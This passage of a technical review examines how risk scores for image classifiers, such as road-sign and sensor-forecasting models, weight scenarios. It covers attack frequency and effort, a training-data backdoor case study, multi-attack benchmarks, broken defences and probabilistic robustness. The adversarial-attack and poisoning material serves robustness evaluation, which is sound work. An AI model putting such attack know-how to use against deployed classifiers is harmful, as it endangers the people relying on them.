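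Because reweighting is easy, a manufacturer that has seen the eight or ten key risk indicators of its own model may also be tempted to look for plausible weights that put the model first. Even an honest user can be misled by trying many weights and many models on the same stored test pictures, since some model will come out ahead partly by luck. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) states this as a formal problem. In each round, an analyst submits a model and requests a weighting, and may base both on all earlier results. The benchmark must then report the lowest weighted risk among the models so far to within an error ε, and must succeed in every round with a probability of at least 1 − β. For a risk tensor, the simplest precautions are to fix the weights before looking at the results and to set aside some test pictures for the final comparison.

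### Later uses in factories and sensor networks

Jaekel, Alvela Nieto and colleagues (2022) follow much the same procedure in *Risk Assessment for Artificial Intelligence Applications in Manufacturing*. They define deployment scenarios, identify what might disturb a model during training or use, and estimate the damage its outputs could cause. They applied the method to existing models in two real manufacturing settings and weighted the possible errors by their likelihood. The disturbances were changes in the industrial environment and in the properties of the products, which are closer to a real distribution shift than rain added to CIFAR-10 images. The method also suits factories because a company can count how often a product varies or a machine setting changes.

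Tests of forecasting models for industrial sensors have developed a similar structure, with a different way of combining scenarios. Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness*, disturb sensor readings in ways such as drift, noise, missing data and frozen values. For each disturbance they raise the severity *s* from 0 to 1 and average the ratio of the model's ordinary error to its error under the disturbance. A result R_d near 1 means that the disturbance does little harm, and a result near 0 means that the model fails. They then multiply the results:

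$$R(f)=\prod_{d}R_d(f)$$

They chose multiplication because an average can hide a complete failure in one scenario. In an invented example, one model scores 0.9 under three disturbances and 0.05 under a fourth, while another scores 0.65 under all four. Averaging ranks the first model higher (0.69 against 0.65), but multiplying ranks it lower (0.04 against 0.18).

The product has no unit of damage and doesn't account for likelihoods, so a fault that happens once in ten years can lower the score as much as one that happens daily. Each further disturbance with a result below 1 also lowers the score, so scores from lists of different lengths aren't comparable. Because R_d is relative to the model's own ordinary error, a forecaster that is always bad can score well. With expected loss, a rare failure counts for little, but a user who considers it intolerable can assign it a high loss and keep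 its true frequency.

Another driving benchmark, *MSC-Bench* (2025), weights all corruption types equally, regardless of how common each is on the road. It tests perception from several sensors at once, divides accuracy under each corruption by accuracy on clean data, and averages the results.

In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues no longer combine the scenarios into a product. They test models under eight sensor faults and report three figures: the error on clean data, the error under the worst fault, and the worst degradation relative to clean data. On four real datasets, including readings from a wind turbine and from freeway sensors, the model with the lowest clean error did not always have the lowest error under the worst fault. Fault severity is uniformly distributed between 0 and a fixed maximum, which they chose for comparability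 and not from records of real faults. They leave the fault frequencies to each user and recommend the benchmark for screening models, which the user should then test against faults recorded at their own plant.

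## Attacks in a risk score

A weighted sum of key risk indicators needs a share of inputs for every scenario, including attacks. For rain, this share has nothing to do with the model. It rains as often on a car with a good sign classifier as on a car with a bad one. An attacker, however, can buy the car, try out altered signs on it and keep the one that works. If none works, the attacker can turn to another manufacturer's cars. The frequency of attacks therefore depends on the model being scored. If *a* is the share of inputs that attackers have altered, the expected risk of a model *f* is

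$$\rho(f)=\big(1-a(f)\big)\,\rho_{\text{ordinary}}(f)+a(f)\,\rho_{\text{attack}}(f)$$

Unlike the share of rain, *a* is a function of *f*.

This affects the comparison between the invented sign classifiers A and B, which misread 90% and 40% of attacked signs, respectively. When attacks made up the same share of inputs for both, A had the lower risk until that share reached 3.7%. But attackers have more reason to target A. If attacks stay at 0.1% of B's inputs but replace more of A's clean inputs, A no longer has the lower risk once attacks reach about 2.3% of its inputs.

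The dependence can also be abrupt. Suppose an attempt costs the attacker half of what a success would bring (another invented figure). Attacking A is profitable because nine in ten attempts succeed. Attacking B loses money, so an attacker who wants only profit leaves B alone. Making a model more robust can therefore reduce both the number of attacks and the share that succeed, and a calculation that assumes a fixed attack frequency misses the first benefit.

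Records of past attacks help only partly, since they describe earlier models and the tools attackers had then. Schwerdtner and colleagues also point out that attackers don't need access to the network they want to fool, because perturbations often transfer between networks that do similar tasks. A car could therefore become an easier target when someone publishes a similar network, even if the car's own software stays the same. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020) lists theft, vandalism and sabotage among attackers' goals, and only some attackers will calculate profits.

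### Scoring attacks without a frequency

One solution is to leave attacks out of the weighted sum and report the error rate under attack beside it. The manufacturer would then see that A has an error rate of about 5.5% in ordinary use and 90% under attack, and B has 7.5% and 40%. Calculating these figures doesn't require a guess about attackers, but the manufacturer still has to choose between the models, because A is better in ordinary use and B is better under attack.

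Testers can instead assume that an attack always occurs, as worst-case risk and the RobustBench rankings do. The result is useful for measuring how often the model fails if someone attacks it, but it does not forecast damage. Adding it to the weather averages at full weight would treat every road sign as altered.

A third approach is to measure how much effort an attack takes. Serban (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, argues that an evaluation must include the effort an attacker needs to break a defence that she knows. Car makers already use a related idea for ordinary cybersecurity. Under ISO 21434, a road vehicle security standard, analysts rate the feasibility of an attack before they determine its risk. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) automates parts of this procedure and works through the example of a headlamp that goes out during night driving. The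 software takes a rating of the harm, then identifies possible threats and traces the attacker's path to the lamp.

Effort has the advantage that a tester can measure some of it in a laboratory. To turn it into a frequency, the tester would still need to know how many people want to attack, what resources they have and what they would gain.

### Damage and effort in the Risk Measurement Framework

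Schröder and Breier tried to measure the effort needed to attack road-sign classifiers in their Risk Measurement Framework, presented at the ARES security conference in 2024. They followed ISO/IEC 27004:2016, a standard for measuring information security. An organisation using it chooses attributes, measures each one, combines the measurements and compares the result with decision criteria to obtain an indicator.

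The attack in their case study is a backdoor, which differs from the adversarial perturbations discussed so far. The attacker alters training pictures so that the model learns to respond to a hidden pattern and later mislabels signs that carry it. The attacker therefore needs access to the training data before the model is finished.

Schröder and Breier trained a small network on German road signs, without any countermeasures. They then poisoned half of the training pictures, aiming to have them all classified under a single label. Accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.06. They reported four results:

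| Indicator | How they calculated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| extent of damage | four accuracy measures after the attack, each subtracted from 1, then added | 4.62 |
| attack steps | 10 for the knowledge needed, 6 for reaching the goal, 5 for aiming at specific or random labels | 21 |
| attack time | duration of training with the attack | 1,037.23 seconds |
| computing resources | hardware use during the attack | 9% of the processor and 8,137.81 MB of graphics memory |

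The damage figure is wrong. After the attack, accuracy was 0.06, average precision 0.02, average recall 0.02 and the F1 score 0.01. Subtracting each from 1 and adding the results gives 3.89, and four such values cannot total more than 4. The undamaged network's figure, reported as 0.1, should be 0.22 by the same method.

Even a corrected sum would measure damage poorly. Precision is the share of pictures labelled as a given sign that do show that sign, recall is the share of pictures of that sign that the model labels correctly, and F1 is calculated from these two. Adding all three to accuracy counts many of the same errors several times. The sum also gives mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit no more weight than confusing two speed limits.

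The other three indicators describe effort, and Schröder and Breier concluded that they could not merge them into one value. The measurements are in seconds, percentages, megabytes and numbers of steps, which have no common unit. The researchers also saw no simple way to normalise them, because the factors behind effort are complex and affect one another. Attack time, for example, has no known maximum, whereas accuracy runs from 0 to 1. Finally, they had no comparable measurements of other attacks, so they could not say whether 21 steps is a lot.

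The separate figures also have problems. Any sub-goal the attacker must reach counts as one step, so choosing a backdoor pattern counts as much as training a substitute classifier, and dividing the same attack into more steps would make it look harder. Time and processor load depend on the machine, in this case a desktop with an ordinary gaming graphics card. None of the figures directly measures how hard it is to gain control of half the training data, which could be the greatest obstacle.

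Money might serve as a common unit, with a price for working hours, hardware and access, though the price of an attack would change over time. The first person to develop an attack pays for the research, and later attackers can reuse the code. Schröder and Breier, for example, ran their attack with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software package that already included it.

Some attacks can be ranked by difficulty without a common unit. If one attack does the same damage as another with fewer steps, less time and less hardware, it is easier. If it is faster but needs a much larger computer, which attack is easier depends on the hardware the attacker has.

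Schröder and Breier nevertheless classified the risk as critical on a three-level scale from ETSI, a European standards body, arguing that the attack did great damage with little effort. The scale depends partly on likelihood, because its lowest level is for risks where an attack is improbable. They did not measure how probable an attack was, and they had no other attacks to compare, so calling the effort low was a judgement.

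### Many attacks in one number

An attacker can also choose between different kinds of attack. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, built a benchmark that summarises a model's results under many of them. They describe the problem as a game between a developer and an attacker. The environment fixes a set *K* of attacks that can occur in use. The developer knows a set *K*_learner, which may contain all, some or none of these attacks, and trains a model *h* with that knowledge. The attacker then applies the attacks in *K*, each of which searches for the perturbation that raises the loss of *h* the most. The developer wins if

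$$\frac{\text{err}(h;K)}{\min_{h^*}\text{err}(h^*;K)}\le\gamma$$

In words, the model's error must be at most γ times the lowest error that any model of the permitted kind could achieve.

The error over several attacks can be an average or a maximum:

$$\text{err}_{\text{exp}}(h;K)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{P}(K)}\big[\text{err}(h;P)\big]\qquad \text{err}_{\max}(h;K)=\max_{P\in K}\text{err}(h;P)$$

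*P* is one attack, and 𝒫(K) gives how often the attacker chooses each. Dai and colleagues offer the average for cases in which the developer knows these frequencies. Because the frequencies do not depend on the model *h*, the average assumes an attacker who adapts every perturbation to the model but never switches to the type of attack the model handles worst. The maximum assumes an attacker who always switches to that type.

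Even the maximum error across attack types assumes that an attacker uses one type for all pictures. Suppose colour changes fool a model on half the pictures and small distortions of shape fool it on the other half. The maximum error is 50%, but an attacker who can choose separately for each picture always succeeds. Dai and colleagues chose not to rank models by this stricter measure, because a single attack that no model can withstand would dominate every score.

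They corrected for difficulty with a competitiveness ratio, which compares a model's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy attainable against that attack, written acc\*:

$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}\right]\qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\cdot\min_{P}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

Since acc\* is unknown, it is estimated by training a small network, ResNet-18, specifically against each attack and averaging three runs. In an invented example, a model has 60% accuracy under one attack and 5% under another, while the networks trained against those attacks have 75% and 50%. The model's ratios are 80% and 10%, so its average score is 45 and its worst-case score is 10.

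The benchmark covered 16 CIFAR-10 models and nine types of attack. Three types limit pixel changes by different measures of distance. The others shift colours, move pixels, stretch the picture elastically, alter its compressed JPEG form in two ways, or limit the change by a measure closer to human perception. Each type had 20 attack budgets, giving 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. No model had been trained against the full set of attacks.

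| Ranking in 2023 | Place | Accuracy without attack | Competitiveness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| average | 1 | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| average | 2 | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| average | 3 | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| worst case | 1 | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| worst case | 2 | 71.58% | 3.04 |
| worst case | 3 | 72.14% | 2.47 |

All 16 models therefore did worse than random guessing against at least one attack. A program that gives every picture the same label is right on 10% of CIFAR-10, with or without an attack. Since acc\* cannot exceed 100%, the program's worst-case ratio would be at least 10, about three times the best score in the table. The benchmark's rules exclude such a program because it has no usable gradients, but the comparison shows that a better worst-case score does not necessarily mean a more useful model.

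The top three in the worst-case ranking came fourth to sixth in the average ranking and had the lowest accuracy without attack. Elastic distortions and moved pixels were the hardest attacks to withstand. In further experiments that used perceptual attacks in training, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because of elastic distortions, so a developer who tracked only the average would have missed the decline.

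The average has two drawbacks as a risk score. First, Dai and colleagues gave all 180 attacks and the case of no attack equal weight, so ordinary pictures make up only 1/181 of the average. Second, dividing by acc\* makes a correct answer count for more where the specialist is less accurate. One percentage point of accuracy adds 5 points to the ratio where the specialist reaches 20%, but only 1.25 where it reaches 80%. This adjusts fairly for the difficulty of an attack, but a misread stop sign is just as dangerous when other models would have misread it too. The ratio therefore can't replace the loss in a calculation of expected damage.

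The paper's second measure, the stability constant, is meant to show whether robustness falls sharply when an attack differs slightly from those used in training:

$$L(h)=\max_{P,\,Q}\frac{|\text{acc}(h,P)-\text{acc}(h,Q)|}{|s(P)-s(Q)|}$$

*P* is an attack known to the developer, *Q* is any other attack in *K*, and *s* is the difficulty of an attack, measured by the specialist network's error. The maximum covers only pairs whose difficulties differ by no more than a limit α, which Dai and colleagues set at 3%. A low constant is good, but a tiny denominator can make the constant very large. If a model's accuracy differs by 16.5 points between two attacks whose difficulty differs by one three-hundredth of a point, the constant is 4,950. The winner of the worst-case ranking had a constant of 4,947, and the model in third place had 1.75. The third-place model had seen no attacks in training,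 so there were hardly any pairs to compare, and its constant fell to 0 when α was reduced to 1%. Dai and colleagues compare constants only between models trained on the same attacks.

### Stronger attacks lower the score

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed perturbations, so the attack loss in a weighted sum is a lower bound. Adding another attack can only lower the accuracy or leave it unchanged, provided a picture counts as correct only when the model withstands every attack. Dai and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks to save time, so running all four could lower their accuracies. The bound may also be much tighter for one model than for another, so a stronger attack can reverse their ranking.

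The competitiveness ratio doesn't have this property. A stronger attack lowers the accuracy of the tested model and may also lower that of the specialist. If the specialist's accuracy falls by a larger proportion, the tested model's ratio rises.

Some attacks fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Croce and Hein explain that in very confident networks, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves an attack that follows the gradient's sign with no direction to move in. Multiplying all the network's raw outputs by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any predictions. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) likewise found defences that distorted the loss so that attacks failed, without making the models robust.

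More careful testing has not removed the problem. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against attacks designed for them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) still circumvented all 13 published defences it examined, reducing accuracy well below the original claims. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence whose accuracy fell to 0% when he changed one line of its evaluation code. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), adversarial training is the only family of empirical defences that researchers have not broken.

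An attack result in a risk score needs the name of the attack, its settings and a date. A proof that the model withstands every allowed perturbation on some share of pictures would add a lower bound on its accuracy under attack. In an invented example, if testers could prove robustness on 20% of pictures and the strongest attack they tried left 45% correct, the error rate under attack would lie between 55% and 80%, and they could use both limits in the weighted sum.

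### Guided complement entropy after 2020

In the neurocat and Volkswagen study, training with guided complement entropy appeared to protect models against attacks. This loss evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes. Given a picture of a cat, the model should rate "dog" no more likely than "lorry", which is meant to keep any wrong class from coming close to the top probability.

The original paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2019), already contained reasons for doubt. It tested a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10. The first four rows below use a budget of 0.04 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, or about 10/255.

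| Attack | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with guided complement entropy |
|---|---|---|
| one step | 14.76% | 41.22% |
| 10 steps | 0.25% | 19.59% |
| 40 steps with momentum | 0.00% | 15.44% |
| 40 steps from a random start (projected gradient descent) | 0.00% | 5.91% |
| Carlini–Wagner, no fixed budget | 0.00% | 0.80% |

The advantage is large against a single-step attack but nearly disappears against projected gradient descent, where accuracy is below random guessing. The Carlini–Wagner result is less informative because that attack may make larger changes when smaller ones fail. Chen and colleagues also combined their loss with adversarial training, but this barely improved accuracy. At the same budget, accuracy under projected gradient descent was 41.57%, compared with 41.50% for adversarial training alone.

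A later comparison by Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, gave mixed results. They were promoting a rival method, so they had an interest in the outcome. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, guided complement entropy kept 24.4% accuracy under projected gradient descent with a very small budget of 0.005, compared with 11.4% for ordinary training. But the ordinary network was much worse even without an attack, with 40.2% accuracy compared with 64.5% for guided complement entropy. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, guided complement entropy did slightly worse than ordinary training, at 8.9% compared with 11.3%. Their explanation is that the correct class has a lower probability when there are many classes, so evening out the others creates a smaller gap.

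Nobody appears to have published an AutoAttack result for guided complement entropy, or an attack designed against it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* broke a different defence that replaces the training loss, chosen as representative of the type. The existing results are enough to reject guided complement entropy as strong protection on CIFAR-10, since a further attack could only lower the 5.91%.

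The effect on a composite score depends on the attack and its weight. Under the one-step attack, a model trained with guided complement entropy is 26.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained the ordinary way. If attacks made up a quarter of the total weight, as in the neurocat and Volkswagen study, this would lower the composite error rate by 6.6 points. Under projected gradient descent, the same weight would lower it by only 1.5 points, which a small loss of accuracy in fog or rain could cancel.

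## Probability of failure instead of the worst case (PRBench, 2025)

A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists near a picture, but not how common such perturbations are. Probabilistic robustness measures how common they are. It is the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation of the input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for an input x with correct label y as

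$$\text{PR}(x,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\Pr(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\big]$$

The tester draws δ from a stated distribution that contains only perturbations up to the size γ. The indicator **1** equals 1 if the model f still gives the correct label and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of harmless draws. A worst-case test uses the same indicator but takes the minimum:

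$$\text{AR}(x,\gamma)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\gamma}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}$$

AR stands for adversarial robustness. It is 0 as soon as a single perturbation within the budget causes an error.

If each error counts as a loss of 1, then 1 − PR is the inner average in the formula for expected risk, so a tester can use it in a weighted sum of scenarios without converting units.

### A failure rate of 1 in 10,000

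Suppose a camera is pointed at a stop sign, and 1 in 10,000 of the noise patterns its sensor produces makes the classifier fail. The image fails the worst-case test, just as it would if every pattern caused an error, but its probabilistic robustness is 0.9999. At 30 frames per second, with fresh noise in each frame, the classifier would misread the sign about once every five and a half minutes. An attacker who can choose the noise pattern could make it fail in every frame.

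Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between the average and the worst case. It is the average loss over the worst share *q* of the draws:

$$\text{CVaR}_q=\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Here ℓ is the loss of a single draw and α is a threshold. The minimizing α separates the worst share *q* of draws from the rest. If the loss is always 0 or 1 and failures have probability *p*, the expression in braces changes linearly from *p/q* at α = 0 to 1 at α = 1, so CVaR is the smaller of these two values.

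| Draws included | CVaR if 1 in 10,000 fails |
|---|---|
| all | 0.0001 |
| worst 1% | 0.01 |
| worst 0.1% | 0.1 |
| worst 0.01% | 1 |

In a million draws, about 100 fail. The worst 1% is 10,000 draws, including those 100, so its average loss is 0.01. The worst 0.01% is the 100 failures alone, so its average loss is 1. Changing *q* thus moves the measure from the average to the worst case. The only exception is a harmful pattern that is a single point among infinitely many. Its probability is zero, so CVaR stays at 0 for every *q*, although the model fails the worst-case test.

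A small *q* suits a user who wants rare failures to count heavily. But the result is no longer an expected loss, so a tester can't add it to the average losses for fog and rain and treat the total as an expected loss. Two CVaR results are comparable only if they use the same *q*.

### How many draws a rare failure requires

If failures have probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent draws contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough failure-free draws to bring this chance down to 5%:

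$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs 29,956 random draws without a failure. If one draw fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total. An attacker who knows nothing about the model would also have a 95% chance of finding a 1-in-10,000 failure by trying about 30,000 random patterns.

These numbers are for one picture, so checking 10,000 test pictures individually would take 300 million runs of the model. Webb and colleagues, who gave the first formal definition of probabilistic robustness in 2019, reduced the work with multi-level splitting. This method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could be split into four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The tester keeps the tenth of the draws that come closest to an error, uses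 them to generate new draws that are at least as close, and repeats this until some fail. Each step needs far fewer draws than a direct search.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) presents a method that avoids sampling. It divides the input space into regions and looks for those in which the network is always safe or always unsafe, concentrating on the boundary between the two. The probabilities of these regions give lower and upper bounds on the failure rate. The verification step is still slow, and the regions have to be boxes or slanted boxes.

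### What PRBench measured

PRBench is the first benchmark devoted to probabilistic robustness. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know which training methods improve it, and whether training against attacks does so as a side effect. They evaluated 229 models with ten architectures on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to a 50-class part of ImageNet. They give the number of training methods as 13, although the groups they list contain 12:

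- ordinary training
- six forms of adversarial training
- four methods based on random noise, three of which add one noisy version of each picture, while the fourth draws 20 versions and minimises their CVaR
- a hybrid called AT-PR, which runs several attacks on a picture and trains on the result surrounded by the largest region of further errors.

For each model, PRBench measures accuracy on clean pictures, accuracy under four attacks including AutoAttack, and training time. It measures probabilistic robustness both as an average over pictures, at budgets from 8/255 to 0.12 (about 31/255), and as the share of pictures whose probabilistic robustness reaches a threshold such as 99%. It also measures the generalisation error, which is the difference between the robustness results on training and test pictures. This error is large if a model is robust mainly on pictures it has already seen.

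The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are typical. All figures except the times are percentages, and the noise is uniform.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | PR at 8/255 | PR at 0.12 | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 94.85 | 0.00 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 3 |
| uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.00 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 0.00 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 61 |
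| adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 30 |
| adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55 | 44.77 | 99.63 | 94.72 | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 160 |

Zhang and colleagues added their own variant, KL-PGD, which searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's output probabilities instead of the one that most raises the ordinary training loss.

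AutoAttack finds a perturbation that fools the ordinary network on every picture, yet the network still answers correctly in 97.64% of random draws at the same budget. Harmful perturbations therefore exist around all the pictures but are rare around most of them. Training on noise makes them rarer but does not help against an attacker. Adversarial training improves both results. Its advantage under noise grows with the size of the noise and also holds for Gaussian noise and for Laplace noise, which contains more extreme values. Zhang and colleagues conclude that probabilistic robustness usually comes "for free" with adversarial training.

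The CVaR network had 33.45% accuracy under 20 steps of projected gradient descent but 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so it would have looked much better if tested only with the weaker attack. Guided complement entropy's good results had also disappeared under stronger attacks.

Size and pretraining can evidently also make a network much less sensitive to noise without protecting it against an attacker. After ordinary training, ViT-Large, a large transformer pretrained on other images, kept 88.07% of its correct answers at a budget of 0.12, compared with 47.07% for ResNet-18, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was still 0%.

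Zhang and colleagues drew 100 perturbations per test picture, which is plenty for an average over thousands of pictures. But for a single picture, 100 draws without a failure only imply with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. A picture passes the 99% threshold if at most one draw fails, so a picture with a true failure rate of 2% would still pass about four times in ten. The benchmark therefore can't identify pictures with a failure rate as low as 1 in 10,000.

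### The costs of adversarial training

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on the method. On CIFAR-100, one method raised probabilistic robustness at 8/255 from 85.02% to 99.08% but lowered clean accuracy from 76.03% to 59.65%.

The generalisation error also rose. After training with projected gradient descent, accuracy under a 20-step attack was 25 points higher on the training pictures than on the test pictures. The reported gap in probabilistic robustness at 8/255 was 11.4 points, compared with 6.24 for ordinary training and 4.83 for training on uniform noise. These three gaps don't fit the stated definition of probabilistic robustness, which includes only pictures that the network classifies correctly without noise. The adversarially trained network scored 99.63% on such test pictures, so its score on the training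 pictures could be at most 0.37 points higher. Zhang and colleagues probably also counted pictures that the network misclassifies without noise, in which case much of the 11.4 points is the usual gap in accuracy on unaltered pictures.

They also offer a theoretical explanation. The result, with simplified symbols, is an upper limit on the difference between the average loss R on new data and the average loss R_S on *n* training pictures after *T* training steps:

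$$|R-R_S|\le\frac{1}{n}+\frac{2\lambda^2+n\lambda\eta}{s\,(n-1)}\,T$$

λ limits how fast the loss can change when the network's weights change, and *s* limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. The term η comes from taking a maximum over perturbations. A small change in the weights can make a different perturbation the worst one, so the slope of the training loss can jump. Training on random noise has no such maximum, so η is zero and the upper limit on the gap approaches zero as the number of pictures grows. In adversarial training, the upper limit approaches ληT/s, and η increases with the attack budget. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, it makes the larger gap in adversarial training plausible but doesn't prove that η causes it.

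The loss of clean accuracy matters more for a risk score than the phrase "for free" suggests. PRBench calculates probabilistic robustness only over pictures that the model classifies correctly without noise. This is reasonable because a model that is consistently wrong isn't robust in any useful sense. But a risk score for a car should also count the signs that its classifier always misreads. Multiplying probabilistic robustness by clean accuracy gives an estimate of how often the model is right on noisy pictures overall. The estimate leaves out only the few pictures that the model classifies correctly because of the noise.

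| Training of ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

At 8/255, the network with ordinary training is now 9 points better than the one trained with projected gradient descent, although its probabilistic robustness is lower. Training on Gaussian noise is better than both forms of adversarial training at the first three budgets, and only KL-PGD clearly beats it at the largest. For ViT-Large, ordinary training gives 86.7% even at 0.12, compared with 85.6% for adversarial training. A manufacturer worried only about sensor noise would therefore often do better without adversarial training. If attacks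 are common or harmful enough, adversarial training becomes the better choice, since every network trained only on clean or noisy pictures has 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Zhang and colleagues also combined seven results into a composite score: clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, two measures of probabilistic robustness, two generalisation errors and training time. They rescaled each result so that the worst method received 0 and the best 1, then took a weighted sum. With equal weights, adversarial training scored highest.

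This score is not expressed in units of damage, and because of the rescaling it depends on which methods are compared. Adding one very slow method would make all the others look equally fast. Ordinary training also gets the top score for generalisation under attack, because its accuracy is about zero on both training and test images. Faster training may matter to a developer, but it does not benefit a passenger. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the weights to suit the use, such as giving attacks more weight for safety-critical systems.

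Based on their results, they propose a "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness. They limit it to their own test conditions and invite others to refute it. Work on such methods has continued, for example in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026).

### When nobody knows the noise distribution

Measuring probabilistic robustness requires choosing a distribution of perturbations, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. PRBench uses uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, which are convenient formulas rather than distributions measured from a camera. At a budget of 0.12, the ordinary ResNet-18 scored 47.07% under uniform noise, but 30.60% under Gaussian noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise.

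Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, first released in November 2025, argue that testers rarely know the true distribution and often have no feasible way to justify one. The team overlaps with that of PRBench. Their proposal is to search a whole set *P* of distributions for the one under which the model does worst:

$$\text{NPPR}(x)=\min_{\omega\in P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\big]$$

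This value provably lies between adversarial robustness and ordinary probabilistic robustness, provided that *P* includes the distribution used for the latter. If *P* includes every possible distribution, it also includes one that always produces the most harmful perturbation, so the result is the same as in a worst-case test. The measure differs from a worst-case test only because the tester chooses a limit on *P*.

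To build the distribution, the estimator feeds features of the picture to a small neural network, which sets the weights, centres and spreads of a mixture of 3, 7 or 12 Gaussians. The program draws noise from this mixture in a space with few dimensions, enlarges it to the size of the picture by smooth interpolation, and compresses it to fit the budget. Over 50 passes through the training pictures, the small network learns to reduce the classifier's margin while the classifier stays fixed. The margin is the difference between the classifier's output for the correct class and its highest output for a wrong class. Picking one of the Gaussians is a discrete step with no gradient, so training uses a soft blend of all of them instead. After training, the experimenters draw noise from the mixture for test pictures and count the classifier's correct answers.

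PRBench tests this on four networks and three datasets. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 16/255, as percentages of the pictures that each network classifies correctly without noise.

| Network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 97.21 | 95.28 | 76.29 | 0.00 |
| ResNet50 | 94.94 | 92.42 | 86.84 | 0.00 |
| WideResNet50 | 96.25 | 94.20 | 81.32 | 0.01 |
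| VGG16 | 93.36 | 89.08 | 74.53 | 0.00 |

ResNet18 ranks first of the four models under uniform noise but third under learned noise, while ResNet50 moves from third to first. The gap between the two scores is wider on harder datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 scores 95.17% under uniform noise and 53.20% under learned noise.

Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative. It is cautious compared with estimates from uniform or Gaussian noise, but less dependable as a lower bound on a model's robustness, because the search can miss worse distributions, just as a weak attack can miss harmful perturbations. Their experiments contain evidence that it did. Noise that can adapt to each picture should do at least as much harm as noise that can't, because the same distribution could be used for every picture. Yet at 16/255 with seven Gaussians, ResNet18 scored 84.17% under noise that depended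 on the picture and 73.25% under noise that did not. The search therefore missed the most harmful adaptable distribution by at least 10.9 percentage points.

Other settings lowered the score further. With noise that depended only on the image's true label, ResNet18 scored 64.88%. Drawing this noise at full image size, without the enlarging step, lowered the score to 36.92%. This version was left out of the main experiments because its training was unstable and would not extend to larger images. On a small set of images, training for 500 passes instead of 100 lowered the score from 39% to 25% with three Gaussians. Published scores should therefore be reported with the search settings, as attack results should.

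The speed comparison with AutoAttack also leaves out training time. Testing ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 took 3.96 seconds, compared with 30.20 for AutoAttack, but the small network first has to learn the noise. This takes 69.45 seconds per pass, or almost an hour for 50 passes. The training is worthwhile only if testers reuse the learned noise many times.

What the learned noise represents is also debatable. Noise from a camera sensor doesn't depend on the correct label of a sign or on a classifier's weaknesses. In the four main results above, the learned noise depended on both the picture and the correct label. On ResNet18 it did more harm than a single-step attack, leaving 76% of the correct answers in place compared with 87%. A distribution trained to cause errors has much in common with an attack, although Wang and colleagues stress that they aren't designing attacks.

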